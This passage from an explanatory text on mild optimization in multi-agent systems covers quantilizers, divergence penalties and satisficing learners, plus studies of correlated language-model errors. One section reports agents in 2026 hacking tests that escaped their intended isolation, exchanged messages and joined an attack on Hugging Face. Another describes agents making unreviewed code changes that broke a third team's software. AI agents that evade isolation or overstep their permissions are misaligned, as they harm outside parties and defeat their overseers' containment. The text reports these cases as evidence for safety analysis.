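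Such a distribution also has to include the coordination that is normal among people. If two traders read the same news, they might pick the same share 5% of the time rather than 0.1%. A limit of 10 then allows the programs to pick the same share up to half the time. The limit is correct relative to what people do, but it protects the market much less.

The agents can meet a group limit without a central program if each one limits its choice *given* what the others have chosen. Writing $Q(a_2 \mid a_1)$ for the probability of the second agent's action given the first agent's,

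$$Q(a_1,a_2) = Q(a_1)\,Q(a_2 \mid a_1) \le \frac{D(a_1)}{q}\cdot\frac{D(a_2 \mid a_1)}{q} = \frac{D(a_1,a_2)}{q^2}$$

With the shared seed, the first program's choice determines the second's. Given the first choice, the second has probability 1, which is 1,000 times its base probability of 1 in 1,000, while the limit is 10 times. If the second program uses fresh random numbers, the limit holds again. This is true even if that program has access to the first one's choice and rates copying it highly, because copying is only one of the 100 options it draws from.

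The limits are harder to apply to agents that talk to each other, because the designer has to know what people would do after receiving the same messages, and there may be no records of that. If the agents also quantilize what they write, each message counts as one more decision and adds another factor of $1/q$.

One weaker guarantee requires neither independence nor data about groups. A joint action can't be more likely than the least likely of its parts:

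$$Q(\vec{a}) \le \min_i \frac{D_i(a_i)}{q}$$

If a harm requires one particular agent to do something that people do once in a million choices, then $q = 0.1$ keeps its probability below 1 in 100,000, however closely the agents are linked. This bound does not prevent the market crash, because the crash consists entirely of ordinary sell orders.

### How similar language models are

Giving each agent its own random numbers is fairly easy, and ordinary sampling from a language model seems to do it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied around their average almost independently, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. But the models' averages were wrong in similar ways. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591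 across questions, so 30 estimates from different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

Shared errors of this kind bring a group closer to the bound for independent quantilizers but do not break it. If the two trading programs had unrelated rankings, their top-hundred lists would have about ten shares in common, and the programs would pick the same share 1 time in 1,000, no more often than people do. The tenfold increase in the table came from their identical rankings. Two AI systems that overrate the same bad option are like the programs with identical rankings.

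Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often two models make the same mistake, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. There, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% at random.

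Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. This suggests that buying the best model from each of several companies may not provide much independence.

Two people who have never met would probably also agree more often than the 33% expected from random choice, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

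Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between these leading models and smaller open ones was much lower, so a group that mixes strong and weak models is more independent.

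The correlation between two models' errors can vary a lot by task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors over 62 tasks, although eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was 0.74. A designer who measures how independent two models are on one task therefore can't rely on the result for another.

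Open-ended requests are closer to an agent's situation because they have many acceptable answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer 100 such requests 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers drawn at random from all the requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but the researchers present this only as a guide to the scale.

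Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% had similarity scores above 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell whether people would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

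They asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. If a designer used these models as the base distribution, two answers drawn at random would both contain the river about 65% of the time, even before a quantilizer selected anything. The bound would still hold relative to the models, but 10 times 65% is more than 100%, so it would rule nothing out. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case.

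### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Most of these figures compare two models at a time, but a harm may require many models acting together. Suppose three agents each make a risky choice half the time, and any two of them are independent. If all three were fully independent, they would all make the risky choice together an eighth of the time. With only pairwise independence, they could do so a quarter of the time or never, depending on how the third agent's choice relates to the first two.

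Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the gap. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are not many, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, a designer who checks the agents only in pairs may underestimate how often they all fail at once.

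Kim and colleagues simulated a harm of this type. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the expected share would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were probably poor fits for the job, so careful human recruiters might also have all rejected them. Still, each firm rejected only three quarters of the applicants, and nobody could have told from that rate that every firm would reject the same fifth.

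### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests in which each agent was meant to solve hacking tasks in isolation from the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently took no part.

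The incident is relevant to the assumption that agents are independent. OpenAI had designed the tests to keep the agents apart, and a designer who multiplied their individual probabilities would have relied on that design. Nothing indicates that the agents were quantilizers or had impact penalties, so the incident is not evidence about how well either method works.

The timing also suggests that the agents influenced one another. When one agent reported progress against Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work and joined in. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for some hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Testing one agent alone would not have measured how likely it was to attack after hearing from the others. To apply the conditional bound here, a designer would have needed to know how people behave in such a crowd.

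Wijk and colleagues also report that the group reached milestones that single agents probably could not have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An impact penalty that compares each agent's actions with doing nothing would not have counted the part of each contribution that mattered only in combination with the others.

The counts are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents for much of the reading. They describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

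### A penalty tested on pairs of language-model agents

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested relative reachability or AUP on groups of language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that research on such agents has mostly looked for side effects during evaluation, for example by giving the agents simulated tools.

The closest test is in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026). Two agents running the same model, GPT-6 Luna, work on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and one needs a change to a file that the other owns. The reviewer who should approve such changes is unavailable, so the owner may make the change without review (a "favour", in the paper's terms). In every task of this test, the obvious change breaks the software of an absent third team, although a harmless alternative exists.

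The researchers tried a penalty for harming the absent team and, separately, two kinds of automatic error report. When something breaks, the basic report lists recently edited files, and the detailed report identifies the change that caused the problem. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
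| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Basic error report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Detailed error report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the harm. In one task, the owner without the penalty raised the size limit shared by all teams from 100 to 1,000. With the penalty, it added a separate limit for the one service that needed it. In another task, the owner made a harmless change without the penalty and no change with it.

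The penalty's own effect is hard to isolate, because the agents in that condition also received repeated feedback about the harm. The detailed error report did almost as well without any penalty and didn't reduce the number of favours. The test covered 200 tasks per condition and a single model.

It also involved harm that the designers defined in advance and that a single edit could cause. Choudhury and colleagues count a favour as harmful if undoing it alone makes the absent team's software work again. This is the actual comparison, so if two favours had each broken the same software, neither would have counted.

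## Mild optimizers with conflicting goals

So far, each quantilizer ranked its actions in a fixed order. When agents have different goals, how one agent ranks its actions often depends on what the others do. Game theory studies such situations, and its central concept is equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. The worked examples below follow from the definitions and are not published results, unless a source is cited.

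### Equilibrium among quantilizers

As noted earlier, no strategy with the same cap on the probability ratio gets more expected utility than a quantilizer, so a quantilizer is still a maximizer within limits. Hold the other agents' strategies fixed, and let $U(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ against them. The quantilizer's distribution $Q$ then solves

$$\max_Q \sum_a Q(a)\,U(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_a Q(a) = 1$$

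To see why, suppose a strategy gives some probability to one action while a better one is still below its cap of $D(a)/q$. Moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected utility. The quantilizer's strategy can't be improved this way because it already gives the best actions as much probability as their caps allow.

With finitely many actions, the strategies within the caps form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them also stays within the caps. The set is also compact (bounded and including its edges), so a best strategy always exists. Expected utility is linear in the agent's own probabilities and continuous in everyone else's, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, in which every agent's strategy is the best its caps allow. If $q$ is no larger than the probability of the rarest action in $D$, no cap is below 1 and the result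 is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on how the agents treat ties. Suppose an inspection robot earns 1 for being in the same aisle as a cleaning robot, and the cleaning robot earns 1 for being in the other aisle. People in both jobs choose aisle A 30% of the time and aisle B 70% of the time. With $q = 0.5$, each robot can choose A up to 60% of the time and B up to 100% of the time. In the only equilibrium, both robots choose each aisle half the time, so the two aisles are equally good for both.

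But if each robot divides the probability between tied actions in proportion to $D$, it chooses A 30% of the time when they tie, not 50%. The cleaning robot then does better in A, the inspector follows it there, the cleaning robot moves to B, and so on. These two programs would never settle into an equilibrium, even though one exists.

### Two farms and one well

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between individual and group interests. Suppose the irrigation programs of two farms share a well. Each can pump moderately (cooperate) or heavily (defect). If both cooperate, each farm gets a payoff of 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore gives the higher payoff whatever the other program does.

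Human farmers in this situation defect 20% of the time. With $q = 0.5$, each program can at most double that rate, so it defects 40% of the time.

| How both programs choose | Each defects | Both defect | Expected payoff for each farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate farmers | 20% | 4% | 2.76 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.5 | 40% | 16% | 2.44 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Maximize | 100% | 100% | 1 |

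With $q = 0.5$, mutual defection becomes four times as likely, which equals the group bound of $1/q^2$. Its probability of 16% is still much lower than the 100% that two full maximizers reach. Mild optimization helps both farms here because each program leaves some of its own advantage unused. At $q = 0.2$ this benefit is gone, since the cap on defecting is 100%.

Each farm has a reason to use a stronger optimizer, though. If one farm switches from imitation to $q = 0.5$ while the other keeps imitating, the first farm's payoff rises from 2.76 to 3.12 and the other's falls to 2.12. If both use $q = 0.5$ and one switches to $q = 0.2$, the farm that switches gets 3.4 and the other only 0.4. Lowering $q$ raises a farm's payoff whatever the other farm does, until the cap reaches 100%. Choosing $q$ is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma, and the farms would probably need an enforceable agreement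 to stay mild.

The base distribution can also shift. Farmers who defect 20% of the time may do so because their neighbours mostly cooperate. If people would match the defection rate of a program that defects 40% of the time, a designer who updates the base distribution raises the program's cap to 80%, and a second update raises it to 100%.

Cooperation between agents isn't always good for everyone else. Suppose the same payoffs apply to two shops, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Two imitators both keep prices high 64% of the time, two quantilizers with $q = 0.5$ do so 36% of the time, and two maximizers never do. Customers therefore do best when the shops are maximizers, even though the shops themselves do best as imitators.

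### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists had a different reason to study agents that don't always choose the best action, namely that people don't either. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, better actions are likelier but no action is certain. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give the general conditions. Each agent's probabilities must change continuously with the expected payoffs, a better action must always be likelier than a worse one, and every action must keep some probability. The most common version uses the logit formula

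$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{e^{U_i(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{U_i(b)/T}}$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ given the other agents' strategies. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. As $T$ approaches 0, the agents approach a Nash equilibrium, and as $T$ grows, they choose every action equally often.

In *Information Theory*, Wolpert derives this formula from the position of an outside observer who knows the other players' strategies and one player's expected payoff. The observer assumes the least by guessing that the player uses the most random strategy that fits this knowledge, meaning the one with the highest entropy, and that strategy has the logit form. Wolpert also interprets the entropy term as a penalty on computation, so a low temperature describes a player able to work out its best move.

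This kind of randomness isn't the same as caution. At the well, defecting is always the better action, so logit players defect more than half the time at any temperature. They defect 77% of the time with $T = 1$ and 66% of the time with $T = 2$, which is still more than three times as often as the farmers. The formula has no base distribution, so raising the temperature moves the players towards choosing at random instead of towards what people do.

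What the temperature can provide is stability. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, study agents that learn from their own rewards and explore at a rate $T$. In a game with $N$ agents, the learning converges to a single quantal response equilibrium if, for every agent,

$$T > \delta (N-1)$$

Here δ is the most that one agent can change another agent's reward for any given action by switching its own action. The result holds in any game with finitely many actions, but each additional agent increases the exploration required. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some games settle with less exploration.

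Suppose two robots meet in an aisle and each passes on its left or its right. They earn 1 each if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. Switching sides changes the other robot's reward by 1, so $\delta = 1$ and any $T$ above 1 guarantees convergence. The robots then choose each side half the time and collide in half of their meetings. With $T = 0.2$, they avoid a collision about 98.6% of the time once they settle on a convention, but the outcome is harder to predict because keeping left and keeping right are both stable.

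Hussain and colleagues found similar losses in their examples, where more exploration led the agents to an equilibrium but lowered their total payoff. They also give a condition under which agents that never settle do better on average than agents at the equilibrium.

### Penalizing divergence from human play

A designer can combine the logit formula with a base distribution by penalizing the agent for moving away from it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give player $i$ the utility

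$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the list of the other players' policies and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, which imitates people. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, and λ sets how much it counts. With the other players fixed, the best policy is

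$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\tau_i(a)\, e^{U_i(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau_i(b)\, e^{U_i(b)/\lambda}}$$

If the anchor policy is uniform, this is the logit formula with $T = \lambda$. At the well, an anchor of 20% defection lowers the defection rate from the logit players' 77% to 52% for λ = 1, and from 66% to 36% for λ = 2.

Unlike $q$, λ sets no fixed cap on the probability ratio. Dividing both sides of the formula by $\tau_i(a)$ shows that the ratio grows exponentially with the utility at stake. Suppose people take some action once in a million choices, and the agent's utility function rates that action above all the others, which it rates equally.

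| Advantage of the rare action | Probability with a divergence penalty, λ = 1 | Highest probability with a quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.001% |
| 15 | 77% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.001% |

This matters most when the utility function is wrong. If an error makes a disastrous action look extremely good, the penalized agent takes it almost every time, but the limit on how often the quantilizer takes it does not change.

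If utilities can't differ by more than Δ, the ratio can't exceed $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, so a designer who knows Δ can still cap the ratio by choosing λ. At the well, Δ is at most 5, so λ = 2.2 keeps the ratio below 10. In longer tasks, Δ covers all future rewards and may be very large or unknown. The exponents also add across independent agents, so the limit for $n$ of them is $e^{n\Delta/\lambda}$.

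Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the divergence of the player's average policy from the anchor is at most $1/\lambda$ times an upper bound on the player's rewards. This limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which, as shown earlier, is a poor substitute for capping the ratio itself when the aim is to prevent disasters.

### Human-like agents in Diplomacy

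Jacob and colleagues wanted to build agents that play well with people, rather than to prevent disasters. One of their tests was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so success depends on cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

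On each turn, the program considered up to 30 likely moves per player, taken from a network that imitated human games. It then repeatedly adjusted each player's policy towards the anchor and towards moves that did well against the other players. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network in games against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher and predicted human moves slightly better than the same kind of search without a penalty. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the agent stronger, at least against the programs in these tests.

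*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method and tested it against people. Its agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as differing in how closely they followed the human anchor, so it drew a value of λ for each player from a range. For its own moves it used a very low value, 0.0001 after the first turn. The researchers trained two versions, named High and Low for the λ values used in training.

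The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid participants by the hour and not for results. Four programs played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus; BRBot, which had trained to do as well as possible against imitation players; and DORA, which had learned only from games against itself.

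| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 participants with at least 5 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which also adjust for opponents' strength and starting country. An equal share of the score would be about 14%. Bakhtin and colleagues state that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early. DORA's low rank is clearer evidence, because an earlier version had done very well when playing with copies of itself. Three expert players judged the programs' moves without knowing the programs' names, and each most wanted to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

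These results make the race towards stronger optimizers at the well look less inevitable. When success depends on working with people, an agent's owner has a selfish reason to keep it familiar with human conventions. But the owner can do this without strictly limiting the agent's own moves. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so the cap on the probability ratio is $e^{1/\lambda}$. That is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1, and for the λ = 0.0001 that Diplodocus used in play, it has more than 4,300 digits.

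The tournament measured playing strength, and a player's score is a share of a fixed total, so Diplodocus could only gain at the expense of the six people in the game. Nobody outside the game could be harmed. Each game also had only one Diplodocus, so the tournament is weak evidence about what happens when most of the players are penalized agents.

### Learners that accept a good enough result

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting a result that is good enough. A satisficing learner has an aspiration level, the lowest payoff it will accept. It repeats its last action if the payoff reached this level and otherwise tries something else. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) showed that two such learners end up cooperating most of the time in games that include the prisoner's dilemma, if they adjust their aspirations slowly and random changes to them are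 rare.

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended this to more agents and more actions. Each agent divides some units of a resource between a private goal and a shared one. The average reward is 1 if everyone gives everything to the shared goal and 0 if nobody gives anything, but each agent always does better by giving less. An unsatisfied agent picks its next action at random. In a typical experiment, agent $i$ updates its aspiration $\alpha_i$ after each reward $R_i$ by

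$$\alpha_i \leftarrow 0.99\,\alpha_i + 0.01\,R_i$$

Aspirations start above what cooperation can provide and fall slowly. If one of two agents exploits the other, the exploited agent stays unsatisfied and keeps changing its action, so the exploiter's high reward doesn't last. Full cooperation is usually the first outcome that satisfies both agents, after which neither changes its action again. The agents don't need to know the game or see each other's actions.

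Two satisficing learners usually reached full cooperation or came close. The method worked less well in larger groups. With ten agents and several actions each, the average reward approached 0.5, what agents would get by choosing at random. Ordinary Q-learners mostly ended up giving nothing but occasionally cooperated.

Stimpson and Goodrich also tested learners that choose by the logit formula. With five agents, the average reward was 0.5 when they chose completely at random, 0.36 when they moderately favoured better actions and 0.012 when they strongly favoured them. This is direct evidence that a group can do worse when each member optimizes harder.

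A satisficing learner tends to stop giving when the other agents always give nothing, so a single selfish agent can't exploit it for long. A coalition of clever agents might still manipulate it. Crandall and Goodrich later concluded in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* that the algorithm probably converges to nearly Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which no agent could gain much without another losing.

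Efficiency among the learners doesn't make the method safe for others. If the two shops used it, they would probably learn to keep prices high without communicating. While searching, a satisficing learner also tries every action with equal probability, including any that people would never take. It settles for a good enough result, but it has no base distribution that would make dangerous actions rare.

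### Newer work on stability

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used these ideas to make groups of agents more predictable. Gonzales and colleagues study a risk-averse version of quantal response equilibrium that Mazumdar and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each agent gives extra weight to the possibility that the others' actions turn out badly for it. They prove that a small error in the estimated payoffs changes these agents' policies only slightly, whereas the same error can lead to a completely different Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, agents trained this way did about as well as others with partners from their own training, and were much more robust than agents based on Nash equilibria with unfamiliar partners.

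Risk aversion protects the agent's own payoff. A risk-averse robot avoids collisions that would damage its cargo, but it has no reason to avoid blocking a fire door if doing so doesn't affect its payoff.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to groups of language models in *DICE*. They argue that such groups are often unreliable because the agents could work together in several ways and nothing determines which one they will use. For example, one agent may divide up a problem while another expects a debate. DICE adds an entropy term to each agent's objective, with a temperature that can differ between agents and situations. If this term outweighs the agents' influence on one another, the group has exactly one equilibrium. The researchers admit that this condition can be too strict for large language models and treat it mainly as a guide to design.

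One version of DICE selects prompts for unchanged models, and the other fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, they were more accurate than comparable methods by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively. The evaluation also covered token use and signs of instability. The accuracy gains support the claim that regularization helps a group coordinate on its task, but they don't indicate fewer side effects.

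Stability and harm to others can be unrelated. In the corridor, suppose each of the three robots gains something by entering and loses nothing when people can't get through. Then no robot's reward depends on what the others do, so δ is 0 and the condition from Hussain and colleagues holds at any temperature above zero. The robots always settle into a single equilibrium, however often that equilibrium blocks the corridor. The table shows how often at least two robots are inside if human drivers choose this route one time in ten.

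| How the three robots choose | Blocked if entering is worth 1 | Blocked if entering is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate drivers | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Quantilize with q = 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Divergence penalty with λ = 1 | 14% | 99% |
| Logit formula with T = 1 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| Maximize | 100% | 100% |

The quantilizers block the corridor almost four times as often as imitators would, but this rate does not rise as the route becomes more valuable. Robots with the divergence penalty stay fairly close to human driving only when little is at stake.
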